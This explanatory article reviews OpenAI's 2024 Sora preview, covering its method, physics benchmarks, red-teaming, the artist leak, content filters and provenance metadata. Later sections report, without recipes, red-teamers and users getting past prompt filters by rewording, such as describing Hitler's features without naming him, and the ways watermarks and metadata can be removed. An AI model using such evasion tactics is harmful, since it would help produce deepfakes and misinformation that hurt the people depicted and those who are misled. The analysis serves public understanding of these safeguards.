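# OpenAI's February 2024 Sora Preview and Its Safety Section

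## The announcement, the technical report and how Sora worked

Sora was a text-to-video model that produced short videos from a user's typed description. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, first previewed it on 15 February 2024, when it published sample videos and gave access to selected testers and artists. It also published a list of safety steps, which readers can now compare with what followed. OpenAI did not open Sora to the public until 9 December 2024. In March 2026 the company announced the end of the Sora app, website and programming interface, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

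### The two documents

The announcement, OpenAI's *Sora*, was subtitled "Creating video from text" and written for the general public. It included dozens of sample videos, an admission of some weaknesses, a short account of the method and a few paragraphs headed "Safety" (the safety section). OpenAI said it was showing unfinished research to get feedback from people outside the company and to give the public a sense of what was coming.

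OpenAI's technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), had thirteen authors and was meant for researchers. It outlined the method and offered a "qualitative evaluation" of what Sora could and could not do. OpenAI stated near the top that it had left out model and implementation details. The report did not give the parameter count, compression ratio, amount of computing power or size of the training set. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is much more than a text-to-video generator* noted the next day that the company had not commented on where its training data came from.

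The technical report also does not discuss safety. It was not a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's risks, safety tests and safeguards. The announcement is the only source for the safety commitments OpenAI made in February 2024.

### From video to patches and back

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of words, whether the text is a poem or a computer program. OpenAI wanted an equivalent for pictures. Raw pixels are too numerous to serve as tokens, since ten seconds of video at 24 frames a second and 1280x720 pixels contains about 221 million of them.

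OpenAI first trained a network that compresses a video, across both the picture area and time, into a much smaller array of numbers. The space of such arrays is called the latent space, and Sora operated entirely within it. A matching decoder turns the arrays back into pixels.

Sora then cut the compressed video into spacetime patches, small blocks that each covered a few pixels and a few frames, and handled each patch as a language model handles a token. OpenAI gave no sizes, so the following figures are assumed to show the scale. Suppose the network compresses the ten-second, 240-frame video above by a factor of 8 in each spatial direction and 4 in time. That leaves 60 latent frames of 160x90. Dividing each latent frame into 2x2 patches gives 80 x 45 = 3,600 patches per frame and 60 x 3,600 = 216,000 for the whole video. A single image, which Sora treated as a one-frame video, would give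 3,600 patches, and a one-minute video would give almost 1.3 million.

The generator was a diffusion transformer, a transformer network trained to turn noise into images or video by removing the noise step by step. During training, OpenAI added random noise to clean patches and had the network predict the originals, with the text description as a guide. In the usual notation a noisy patch is

x_t = a_t·x_0 + b_t·ε

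where x_0 is the clean patch, ε is the noise, and a_t and b_t set the proportions at noise level t. Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, later described diffusion training as predicting the noise, in the podcast interview Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. The two descriptions agree, since anyone who has x_t and one of the other two quantities can work out the third.

To make a new video, the system fills a grid with random patches, removes the noise from them over many steps and passes the result to the decoder. The grid's shape determines the length and format of the output, so one model could produce widescreen video, vertical video and still images of up to 2048x2048 pixels.

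Sora refined the whole clip together, whereas some earlier generators worked frame by frame. Peebles credits this with solving the common problem of quality gradually declining over the course of a video. In the standard design, every patch can draw on every other patch through the transformer's attention mechanism, so a dog that walks behind a pillar at second three can still influence what appears at second five. This takes a lot of computation. With the assumed sizes, 216,000 patches make about 47 billion pairs for each round of attention, compared with 13 million for a single image.

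OpenAI also used language models in two ways. Training needs videos with matching text, and most captions are poor, so OpenAI trained a separate model to write detailed descriptions and ran it on every video in the training set. It had introduced this recaptioning technique with DALL·E 3, its image generator. Because users write short prompts, OpenAI had GPT, its language model, expand each one into a long caption like those used in training. The video model therefore often received different words from those the user had typed, which matters for any filter that reads prompts.

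Sora could also take images and videos as input. It could animate a still image, extend an existing video forwards or backwards in time, change a video's style or setting, and blend two unrelated clips into one.

### The world-simulator claim

The technical report's title makes a claim that goes well beyond video production. OpenAI's argument for it starts from abilities it had observed in Sora's output. People and scenery kept their places in three-dimensional space when the camera moved. Objects often persisted after being hidden or leaving the frame (object permanence). Some actions had lasting effects, such as a painter's strokes on a canvas or a man's bite marks in a burger. A prompt that mentioned the video game Minecraft produced a moving game world and a player acting in it.

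OpenAI had built nothing into Sora specifically to handle objects or three dimensions, and it called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale". It also reported that sample quality rose markedly with training compute, and inferred that further scaling was "a promising path" towards general simulators of the physical world. The announcement also linked such simulators to artificial general intelligence.

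OpenAI was fairly open about Sora's failures. The technical report lists shattering glass, which Sora did not model accurately, and eating, which did not always change the food. The announcement gives the example of a person who bites a cookie that then shows no bite mark. The burger example, listed as a success, shows the same kind of event, and OpenAI gave no rate for either outcome. The captions to the failed samples, which survive in the Swedish version, OpenAI's *Skapa video från text*, describe other failures. Archaeologists dig up a plastic chair that does not behave as a rigid object, wolf pups appear from nowhere, and a basketball goes through a hoop and explodes, with the physics wrong and an object changing shape unnaturally.

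A sceptic can reject the inference from realistic videos to a model that keeps track of how the world works, or the inference from improvement so far to an eventual general simulator. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) sets out both sides of the dispute. The optimistic view is that predicting how videos continue pushes a network to learn that things fall and that juice colours water. The opposing view is that a network that learns only from watching videos cannot intervene in what it sees, so it has trouble telling causes from correlations and may rely on common patterns in its training data. Selected samples cannot settle the dispute, but tests with known answers can at least narrow it.

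### Tests against known physics

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, built a toy world in which they knew every law, and defined what a simulator must get right. In their definition, the video has a hidden state z, such as the positions and speeds of objects, which changes by a fixed rule, z_(t+1) = z_t + δF(z_t), where δ is the time between frames. Each frame is a picture of the state at that moment. A model that has learned the rule F should also work for speeds and sizes that were not in its training data.

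The researchers trained video models of Sora's general type, a compression network plus a diffusion transformer, on simulated balls that rolled, collided or fell. The training sets ranged from 30,000 to 3 million videos, and the models from 22 million to 310 million parameters. They measured error as the difference between the balls' speeds in the generated video and in the simulator. For a ball in uniform motion, with a speed and size inside the training range, the largest model trained on the most data had an error of 0.012, almost as low as the 0.010 introduced by the measuring method itself. Outside that range its error was 0.427, and more scale did not reliably help. As the mid-sized model's training data grew, its error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

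Further experiments suggested that this happened because the models tended to imitate the nearest training example. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model might make a slow ball reverse direction for no reason. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model shown a red square might turn it into a ball, because it gave colour more weight than shape.

One result favours OpenAI. Kang and colleagues also tested new combinations of familiar objects, in scenes that each contained four of eight object types. When they increased the training combinations from 6 to 60 and the videos from 600,000 to 6 million, the share of visibly abnormal results fell from 67% to 10%. Variety and quantity rose together, so it is hard to say which caused the improvement, but a model trained on a vast range of real footage would gain both. Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone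 is not enough to uncover physical laws, while Motamed and colleagues read the same experiments as a sign that a model might uncover them with enough data. The models were tiny by Sora's standards, and I don't expect this evidence alone to settle the question.

Motamed and colleagues tested Sora and other commercial and research models. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, uses 66 real experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each experiment twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A model receives either the first three seconds of a video or a single frame, and must generate the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the location, timing and amount of movement match the real continuation. A score of 100 means the match is as close as that between two real takes of the same experiment.

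The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5, and Sora came last of eight entries with 10.0. Yet Sora's videos looked the most real. When Motamed and colleagues showed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated clips, it identified Sora's fakes only 55.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It identified the next most convincing model's fakes 74.8% of the time.

Sora's low score probably exaggerates its weakness. The model often cut to a new camera angle, against instructions, and the scoring counts every such change as wrong movement. Sora also had only one frame to start from, while VideoPoet's best entry had several. Motamed and colleagues expected a version that kept the camera still to do substantially better. But the scoring does not fully explain the result, because human viewers also judged VideoPoet's clips more physically plausible than Sora's in 19 of 25 comparisons,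 and never chose Sora's over the real recording.

### Newer models and OpenAI's later position

Video models have improved since then, though how much depends on the test. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, reported a best score of 62.6 on the original benchmark, more than double the earlier record. They also corrected faults in the benchmark, including unclear prompts and stray movements in the reference videos. On the corrected version, the best of the six models tested scored 34.8, and Sora 2, OpenAI's September 2025 successor to Sora, scored 26.5. A month later, *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reported 40.4 for a new open model, LingBot-Video.

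With the original prompts and scoring, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025 but averaged 12.7 in April 2026. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed the decline with a run from December 2025 but did not establish its cause. Better prompts, which reduced unwanted camera movement, raised the April score to 25.3. Because OpenAI hosts the model and can change it, a score may not hold after the date of the test.

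Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, took a different approach and compared two objects in the same video. Two blocks of different mass on identical ramps, for instance, should reach the bottom together. For most of the laws tested, the score for two quantities A and B that ought to be equal is

S = 1 − |A − B| / (|A| + |B|)

A perfect match scores 1, while a score of 0.42 on a single comparison means that one quantity is nearly four times the other. None of six recent generators averaged above 0.42 across eight kinds of motion, although all scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality.

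Increasing model size raised average scores, but unevenly. Wan 2.2, an open model, rose from 0.205 at 5 billion parameters to 0.419 at 14 billion. NVIDIA's Cosmos 2.5 rose only from 0.148 to 0.199 with a sevenfold increase in parameters, and both families got slightly worse at momentum. Thozhiyoor and colleagues say that size failed to improve physical consistency, which is a stronger claim than their averages support.

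Results on other tests are much better. In *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026), Sora 2 scores 4.84 out of 5 for physics on WorldModelBench, which looks for violations such as objects passing through each other. The results don't conflict, because a video can avoid every gross error of that kind and still have the two blocks arrive at different times. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), which makes a similar distinction, current models capture regularities that go with physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws.

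That may be enough for some purposes. *Video Generation Models in Robotics* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) says video models are widely used for problems that conventional physics simulators handle badly. *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's paper on a newer model, is stricter, saying that an agent can use a generated video only if the changes in the video can be traced to states, actions and contacts.

OpenAI still aims to build world simulators, but expects to reach that goal later. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Peebles compared the first Sora to GPT-1, OpenAI's earliest and weakest GPT language model, and Sora 2 to GPT-3.5. He still attributed much of the progress to scale, but also credited long research into the modelling method. As an example of the progress, a missed basketball shot in Sora 2 usually bounces off the backboard, whereas older models would show the ball curving into the hoop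 to match the prompt. Peebles thought that scientific experiments inside a video model would need at least one more leap in quality. When OpenAI announced Sora's closure, it told Axios that the research team would continue to work on world simulation, now for robotics.

The evidence so far supports a modest version of the 2024 claim. Scale improved coherence and, to some extent, physics, but it has not yet produced a general simulator. Sora was already good at making videos look real, even when it got the physics wrong. This matters more for the safety section, because a misleading video only has to look real to the person watching it.

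### The safety statements, sorted by wording

A red-teamer tries to make a model produce harmful output so that the developer can find the weakness before release. A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories. OpenAI described one classifier that would check the user's request before generation (an input filter) and others that check the finished video before anyone sees it (an output filter). A detection classifier labels a video as made by Sora or not, based on the video itself. C2PA metadata is a signed record of a file's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was made. C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which maintains the standard.

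The table sorts the statements in OpenAI's safety section by the wording of each.

| Status | Statement | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Already done | Image classifiers that review the frames of every generated video before the user sees it | "We've also developed" |
| In progress | Work with red-teamers, experts in areas such as misinformation, hateful content and bias | "We are working with" |
| In progress | Tools to detect misleading content, including a detection classifier for Sora's videos | "We're also building" |
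| In progress | New safety techniques to prepare for deployment | "developing" |
| In progress | Reuse of safety methods from products that use DALL·E 3 | "we're leveraging" |
| Planned | "Several important safety steps" before Sora enters OpenAI's products | "We'll be taking" |
| Planned | Talks with policymakers, educators and artists around the world, about concerns and good uses | "We'll be engaging" |
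| Conditional on a product | C2PA metadata | "We plan to", "if we deploy" |
| Conditional on a product | A text classifier that rejects prompts against OpenAI's usage policies, such as requests for extreme violence, sexual content, hateful imagery, celebrity likenesses or other people's intellectual property | "once in an OpenAI product" |

Two entries fit more than one category. OpenAI was already working with the red-teamers but described their adversarial testing in the future tense. It also described the image classifiers as finished and in use, although Sora was not yet in any product.

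The safety section ends with a statement of belief rather than a further step. OpenAI wrote that it could not predict every use or abuse of the technology, so learning from real-world use was critical to making AI systems safer over time. This is the reasoning behind iterative deployment, the company's practice of releasing in stages and adjusting safeguards based on what happens.

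## Testing and limited access before release

On the day of the preview, OpenAI gave two outside groups access to Sora. It said red-teamers would "assess critical areas for harms or risks", while visual artists, designers and filmmakers would give feedback on how to make the model most helpful to creative professionals.

OpenAI's wording leaves it slightly unclear when red-teaming began. Its post on X said that red-teamers "are" testing the model, while its web page, in a copy from April 2024, said they "will be". That wording was probably there from the start, since Scripps News quoted it when reporting the debut. According to Gulf News, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that red-teaming started on the day of the announcement, so both statements may refer to that day. If so, OpenAI released the sample videos before the red-teamers had found anything.

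### What the red-teamers tested

Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), which was published at the launch and describes two rounds of testing. In early 2024, testers worked with a Sora model that lacked the filters and other safeguards of a finished product. From September into December, red-teamers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generations from the Sora product, with its safeguards at various stages of completion. OpenAI thanks twenty red-teamers by name and one company, Scale AI.

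The later round covered sexual content, violence, self-harm, illegal content and misinformation, as well as ways of evading the safeguards. Testers also uploaded images and videos, including some of public figures, and tried the editing tools. They found that some types of request weakened the protection against sexual content until OpenAI added further safeguards. They also found that the filters on uploads and finished videos needed strengthening, and that users could turn a harmless upload into prohibited sexual, violent or deepfake material. OpenAI used the findings to adjust its prompt filters, blocked-word lists and classifier thresholds.

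OpenAI carried out the adversarial testing it had announced, and the testing changed the product. It is much harder to tell how safe the result was. OpenAI published no results from the early round, not even the number of testers. For the later round, it reported 15,000 generations, but not how many of them broke its rules or how often testers still succeeded after the fixes.

Testers in the early round also used a different model from the one OpenAI released. According to the launch post, OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), the release was a new version called Sora Turbo, which was significantly faster than the February model. Findings about the February model may not hold for Turbo, so the later round matters more. That round continued into December, which left OpenAI little more than a week to act on the last findings.

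OpenAI had a separate procedure for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. As *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* explains, the framework set out four categories of risk for the company to consider when deciding how to use a new model. These were persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI scored each from low to critical, and its rule was to release a model only if every score was medium or lower with safeguards in place.

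For Sora, OpenAI reported no evidence of significant risk in three of the categories, which is plausible for a model that only makes videos. It acknowledged that Sora could pose a persuasion risk through impersonation, misinformation or social engineering (manipulating people into, for example, handing over money or passwords). It listed countermeasures, including blocks on the likenesses of well-known public figures and tools for tracing a video's origin. But it reported no persuasion score and no test of whether Sora's videos changed what viewers believed. Readers therefore can't check whether Sora met the release rule for persuasion, the category where it was most likely to cause trouble.

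### What the artists changed

In the artist programme, OpenAI observed feedback over nine months across more than 500,000 requests from over 300 users in more than 60 countries. That is roughly 1,700 requests per user, and over thirty times the number of generations in the later red-team round.

The artists' views affected the product. They explained how a visible watermark limited their work, and OpenAI decided to let paying users download videos without one, though the C2PA metadata stayed. OpenAI also concluded that a storytelling tool needed more flexibility than ChatGPT on some sensitive subjects. Artists valued being able to upload pictures of real people too, but OpenAI was more cautious about this and began with a small pilot.

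These are reasonable things for a filmmaker to want, but they all point towards fewer restrictions, and a visible watermark mainly benefits people who come across the video later. OpenAI describes no comparable programme for viewers. OpenAI does say that early access also showed where the product needed tighter limits.

OpenAI drew the prompts for its internal safety evaluations from the artists' early access data, red-teamers' examples and synthetic prompts from GPT-4. An artist who was only trying to make a short film could therefore also be supplying test material for the filters.

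### The November protest

On 26 November 2024, thirteen days before the launch, some of the artists opened Sora to the public without permission. They set up a page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where anyone could generate videos through the testers' access. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that this was much less serious than a leak of the model's code and weights. OpenAI still controlled the model, and after three hours it suspended access for all the artists. By then users had made 217 videos, according to Elwes (2024) in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*.

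In their open letter, *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, the protesters (Elwes, Akten and colleagues) wrote that OpenAI had promised them a role as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". They believed it was instead luring them into "art washing", or helping to persuade the world that Sora was good for artists. They said hundreds of people were doing unpaid bug testing, feedback and experimental work for a company they valued at $150 billion, while a competition offered a select few a screening and minimal compensation. They also said that OpenAI had to approve every output before an artist could share it. The signatories did not object to AI as an artistic tool, and they recommended open-source video generators.

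OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool". It said it had been glad to offer free access and would continue supporting artists through grants, events and other programmes. Artnet reported that the testers' only obligation was to keep details of Sora's development confidential. OpenAI fairly answered any suggestion of compulsion, but it did not dispute that the work was unpaid, and it did not mention the approval rule.

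In Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024), another early-access artist called the conditions "more than fair". The artist had months of free use, no duty to report bugs or promote the company, and freedom to publish any work that respected intellectual property rights. The competition prizes were low, at around $1,500, but the artist entered anyway and valued the exposure and paid travel. The artist shared many of the protesters' views, including the wish for open-source models, but could not afford the hardware needed to follow their advice.

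The two accounts conflict on whether artists could publish freely. The rules may have changed during the programme, or OpenAI may have applied them differently to different people. Without the written terms, it's hard to say which account is more accurate.

The evidence on publicity is firmer. In March 2024 OpenAI published "Sora: first impressions", a showcase of seven artists and studios. All of them were favourable, and one was the company's own artist in residence. The director Paul Trillo said he felt "unchained as a filmmaker" for the first time. The programme clearly served as promotion, though favourable quotations don't prove that OpenAI exploited anyone.

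The system card partly supports the protesters' complaint about unpaid work. Artists did not have to write feedback, but their use of the tool produced data that OpenAI used to improve the model's behaviour and its safety evaluations. The artists disagreed about whether free access was fair compensation for this.

### The argument for learning from use

In the safety section, OpenAI argues that releasing Sora iteratively is part of making it safe, because OpenAI cannot predict all misuse and real-world use reveals what testing missed.

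Testing will almost certainly miss some problems. At launch, a ChatGPT Plus subscriber could make up to 50 videos a month, so 300 subscribers using their full allowance would match the later red-team round's output in one month, though most subscribers, unlike red-teamers, are not looking for problems. Some misuse also can't be identified from the video alone. OpenAI gives the example of a protest scene, which is legitimate as fiction but can become disinformation when someone presents it as a real current event.

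Still, OpenAI could predict a good deal. Its February 2024 announcement mentioned misinformation, celebrity likenesses and other people's intellectual property. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) described growing alarm about Sora 2, centred on damage to a shared sense of reality and on people's control of their own likeness, before and after death. The scale and particular formats may have been new, but the problems closely resembled those OpenAI had listed 21 months earlier, so unpredictability is a weak reason for discovering them through release.

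Use also reveals misuse only when someone notices it. For the 2024 launch, OpenAI planned to rely on user reports, automated monitoring and human review. These methods work best on the company's own service, but much of the harm can happen elsewhere. Fortune described Sora 2 videos that people made in OpenAI's app and then spread on TikTok, Instagram, X and Facebook, including fake doorbell-camera footage of strange events. A moderator who sees such a clip in the app may find nothing wrong with it, because whether it deceives anyone depends on how it is captioned on another site and who sees it there.

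Deliberate testing can find some of the same problems. NewsGuard's *OpenAI’s Sora* describes a test of the later Sora product with 20 false claims from the organisation's database. NewsGuard concluded that people who spread political misinformation could easily use such technology to make their claims more convincing. A developer could run this kind of test before release, since the false claims were already on file.

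Even if release teaches something, the argument doesn't establish how wide the release should be. Hundreds of people used Sora in the real world through the artist programme, and OpenAI learned from them without opening it to the public. But OpenAI had chosen those users, and invited filmmakers can't show how fraudsters or harassers will behave. Wider access probably reveals things that a closed programme cannot. That supports releasing in stages, but it doesn't settle whether to launch in March 2024, in December, or a year after that.

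The largest gap in the argument is that it doesn't address who is harmed while the developer learns. Red-teamers and early-access artists have agreed to take part, but people who appear in sexual deepfakes or lose money to fake videos have not, and they may never have used Sora. OpenAI gets the information and the subscription income. It can tighten a filter afterwards to protect others, but that doesn't help the people already harmed. The November protest also showed that withdrawing access has limits, since OpenAI could do so within hours but the videos were already circulating online.

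OpenAI restricted the riskiest uses while it learned. At launch it admitted only adults, blocked sexual deepfakes and let only a small group of closely monitored testers upload images or videos of people. Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) reported that most users could not depict people, but OpenAI's documents describe a narrower limit on uploads. This is iterative deployment at its most defensible, because the feature most dangerous to outsiders reached the fewest users. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes a similar approach a year later, with limited invitations and restrictions on uploads of photorealistic people at first.

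The launch post adds that OpenAI released Sora partly to give society time to explore the technology and "co-develop norms and safeguards", so that the public could learn as well as the company. The February preview had already helped with this by showing people what was coming without giving them the tool. People may well need to use a technology before they can form sensible rules for it, though some of the harm again falls on people who never chose to use it.

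Outsiders can judge the testing and limited access by whether OpenAI reported which misuse it found, how quickly it found it, and what it changed as a result. In December 2024, OpenAI promised to use "early learnings" to adjust its approach and to track how well its safeguards worked, but it set no date for reporting the results and named no measure of success.

### From "not soon" to launch

In February 2024 OpenAI gave no release date for Sora. It told NBC News that Sora would not be "broadly available in our products soon", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI Sora can create jaw-dropping videos from text prompts*. A spokesperson also promised NBC News a system card. Gulf News noted that OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4, its most recent language model at the time. The same interval from February would have put Sora's release in August.

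In March, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, discussed the timing of Sora's release with the *Wall Street Journal*. Hetzner (2024), in *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern*, reported that the interviewer asked whether Murati felt comfortable releasing Sora before the November US elections. Murati called misinformation and harmful bias a consideration and said that "we will not be releasing anything that we don't feel confident on" with regard to global elections. Murati also named cost as an obstacle, since Sora was "much, much more expensive" to run than DALL·E and OpenAI wanted to bring the price down to a similar level. Murati still expected a general release during 2024, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Releases Early Demos of Sora Video Generation Tool*.

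OpenAI launched Sora on 9 December 2024, 34 days after the US election, but not in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. The launch post gives no reason for leaving them out.

Neither the launch post nor the system card gives the election as a reason for the release date, but OpenAI may still have waited for the election to pass. That would be consistent with what Murati said, although she had set a condition (confidence about the effect on elections) rather than a date. Other explanations are also possible. OpenAI had to build a faster model, and even at launch it was still working to make the technology affordable. Red-teamers did not begin testing the product until September, so a release before the vote would have left them two months at most. But OpenAI decided when that testing began, so the late start could also have resulted from caution about the election.

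OpenAI published the promised system card on launch day, so the public could not read about the testing until Sora was on sale.

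## Content filters, detection tools and provenance metadata

### Filters on the request

In the safety section, OpenAI promised a text classifier that would check prompts before Sora generated anything and reject requests for extreme violence, sexual content, hateful imagery, celebrity likenesses or other people's intellectual property.

At the December launch, OpenAI ran each prompt, along with any uploaded image or video, through a general moderation classifier and checked the text against blocklists. A customised GPT model also screened for deception and third-party content. It processed text and uploads together, so it could catch combinations that broke the rules even when each part was harmless alone. Such a model is slow for a filter, but users already had to wait for their video to be generated.

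OpenAI handled some requests on the February list by rewriting the prompt instead of refusing it. A language model edited prompts before they reached Sora, removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms. OpenAI added another rewrite for prompts that asked for the style of a living artist. Someone who named a film star might get a video of a stranger instead of a refusal. That still serves the purpose of the promise, as long as the rest of the prompt doesn't lead Sora to produce the star's face anyway.

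Users can sometimes get past prompt filters by rewording a request. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an example from Sora 2 in 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*. Sora 2 rejected prompts that mentioned Hitler, so users described his black hair, uniform and moustache instead. Red-teamers had got past the 2024 filters in a similar way, with metaphors and suggestive wording.

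### Filters on the finished video

In its February announcement, OpenAI said that image classifiers "review the frames of every video generated" before the user sees it. Many readers would take that to mean every frame, though OpenAI didn't explicitly say so. In December, OpenAI reported that its child-safety classifiers scanned two frames per second of finished video and its election filter scanned one.

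Sora's longest videos at launch ran for 20 seconds. At an assumed 24 frames a second, that makes 480 frames, of which the child-safety classifiers would check 40 and the election filter 20. Sampling is reasonable because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, but it can miss brief images. If something appears for a quarter of a second at a random moment, a filter that checks a frame every half second will miss it half the time, and one that checks every second will miss it three-quarters of the time. OpenAI gave no sampling rates for its nudity, violence and likeness filters.

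### What the scores mean

Recall is the share of violating items that a filter catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. In December 2024 OpenAI published scores for three areas, only one of which, nudity and suggestive content, was on the February list. It said it had also developed evaluations for violence and self-harm but gave no results. It also gave no scores for hateful imagery, celebrities or intellectual property.

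OpenAI tested its nudity checks on about 200 violating samples. The input filters stopped 97.25% of them, and all the checks together stopped 97.59%. About five samples got through, and the output classifiers caught roughly one that the input filters had missed. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 94% to 99%. OpenAI also didn't say how many innocent requests these filters blocked.

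The under-18 classifier had to pick out realistic pictures of children from nearly 5,000 images, while allowing cartoons and other fictitious children. OpenAI rejected uploads that showed real minors and applied stricter limits to text prompts that mentioned them. Recall was 97.86%, so the classifier missed 34 of 1,589 realistic children. Precision was only 80.95%, but erring towards caution is clearly right here, and most of the mistakes were fairly harmless, since 323 of the 366 wrongly flagged images showed fictitious children and 43 showed adults. OpenAI's counts imply an accuracy of 97.4% for realistic adults and 99.3% for fictitious adults, but it printed these figures the other way round, probably by mistake. It acknowledged that age-prediction models can underestimate the ages of people from some racial groups, but published no breakdown by race.

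The filter for deceptive election content had a recall of 98.23% and a precision of 88.80% on about 500 synthetic prompts. Precision depends heavily on how common violations are, and OpenAI did not give the mix. Suppose that half the prompts, 250, were violating. The filter caught about 246 of them, and a precision of 88.80% means it also flagged about 31 of the 250 innocent prompts. Its false-positive rate was therefore 31/250, or about 12%. If a share q of real prompts breaks the rule, precision in actual use is

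precision = 0.982q / (0.982q + 0.124(1 − q))

If one prompt in 1,000 violates the rules (q = 0.001), precision falls to about 0.8%. Out of 100,000 prompts, the filter would correctly flag 98 and wrongly flag nearly 12,400.

Sora almost certainly blocked fewer than an eighth of all innocent requests. The innocent test prompts were probably about elections and close to breaking the rules, and the filter would be unlikely to flag a request for puppies in the snow. But the published precision is a poor guide to how often the filter was right in practice. Judging that would require its false-positive rate on ordinary requests, which OpenAI did not publish.

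### The promised detection classifier

Filters can't help someone who comes across a finished video on another site. For such cases, OpenAI said in February that it was building a classifier that "can tell when a video was generated by Sora". Developers typically train such a classifier on real and generated videos until it can tell them apart by traces such as unnatural texture or odd changes between frames. The classifier then estimates how likely a new clip is to have come from the generator. Because it needs no label on the file, it may still work after someone has removed the metadata. But it can mistake real footage for generated video, and it may fail on video from a newer model or on a heavily compressed copy.

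Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics expert at the University at Buffalo, and colleagues tried some existing detection tools on Sora's sample videos. Lyu said in Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI’s New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora* that the tools did only slightly better than chance.

By June 2024, Chang, Liu and colleagues had combined detectors for appearance, motion and depth in *What Matters in Detecting AI-Generated Videos like Sora?* They reported high accuracy on Sora's clips without having trained on any of them. OpenAI could generate as many training clips as it liked, so it was well placed to match or beat that accuracy.

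OpenAI appears never to have released a Sora classifier. In 2024 it invited research labs and journalism nonprofits to test a detection classifier, but that tool estimated whether an image came from DALL·E 3. For the Sora launch, the system card instead listed an internal reverse video search, which OpenAI said used "technical attributes of generations" to help verify whether a clip came from Sora. Comparing a clip with what the company knows about its own output should involve less guesswork than using a classifier, but only OpenAI's investigators could use the search.

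With Sora 2, OpenAI again listed only "internal detection tools". It may well have a video classifier in-house, and in its February statement it set no date and did not say the public would have access. OpenAI may have done what it literally said, but people outside the company gained very little from it.

*ExposeAnyone* (2026), a study from outside OpenAI, reports that earlier detectors failed on Sora 2 videos, while a new method reached an average AUC of 94.44%. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so guessing would give 50%. The result covers videos of three well-known people, and the method adapts to the individual shown, so it looks more useful for protecting a known person than for screening everything on a social network.

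### Signed metadata and visible watermarks

OpenAI's other approach, planned since February, was to label the video at the source with C2PA metadata. Under the C2PA standard, the software that makes a video writes a manifest, a set of statements about the file's origin, including whether AI produced it. The software adds a hash of the content, a short code that no other content is likely to match, then signs the manifest with a private key.

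A viewer's software can recompute the hash, check the signature with the matching public key and see whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. Any change to the picture or the manifest makes the hash or signature check fail.

A valid signature on a Sora video is strong evidence that OpenAI issued the file and that nobody has altered it since. It can't show whether the events in a video happened, since a signed recording can still mislead. A missing manifest doesn't show whether a video is real or generated, because many real videos have none and anyone can delete one. The system is useful to a newspaper that wants readers to trust its pictures, but much less useful against a fraudster, who has good reason to remove the manifest.

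The main ways of tracing a Sora video differ in what they rely on and who can use them.

| Method | Evidence | Who could check a Sora video | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA metadata | Signed record attached to the file | Anyone with a C2PA reader | Users can delete it and platforms can drop it |
| Visible watermark | Moving logo in the picture | Anyone who recognises the logo | Users can erase it or add it to real footage |
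| Reverse search | OpenAI's information about its own output | OpenAI's investigators | Outsiders depend on OpenAI to run it |
| Detection classifier | Traces of generation in the video itself | No one outside OpenAI, as far as is known | Wrong guesses, especially on new models |

OpenAI carried out the C2PA plan at launch, saying that all Sora videos came with the metadata. It also added a moving visible watermark by default, but said paying users could download videos without it. Every user at launch was a paying subscriber, so taken literally, this made the watermark optional for everyone. OpenAI may have meant only subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan, as it did later with Sora 2.

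Farid and Lyu told Scientific American in February 2024 that OpenAI's planned steps were important but not enough, and that every safety feature has a work-around. This is a fair reason not to rely on any single measure, though a safety feature that takes effort to get around will still stop some people.

Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a research summary published in 2026, recommends linking C2PA metadata to an invisible watermark, which can help recover the metadata if someone removes it. The report says that fingerprinting, which identifies a file by matching its features against stored ones, can support manual investigations but cannot provide high-confidence verification. OpenAI listed fingerprinting alongside metadata and watermarks in the Sora system card, and its reverse search seems to be a fingerprinting tool.

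### The promises under Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with a social app for sharing videos. It departed most clearly from the February 2024 list on intellectual property, allowing copyrighted characters by default unless their owners opted out. 404 Media reported that within hours users were making videos of SpongeBob as a Nazi and Pikachu as a criminal.

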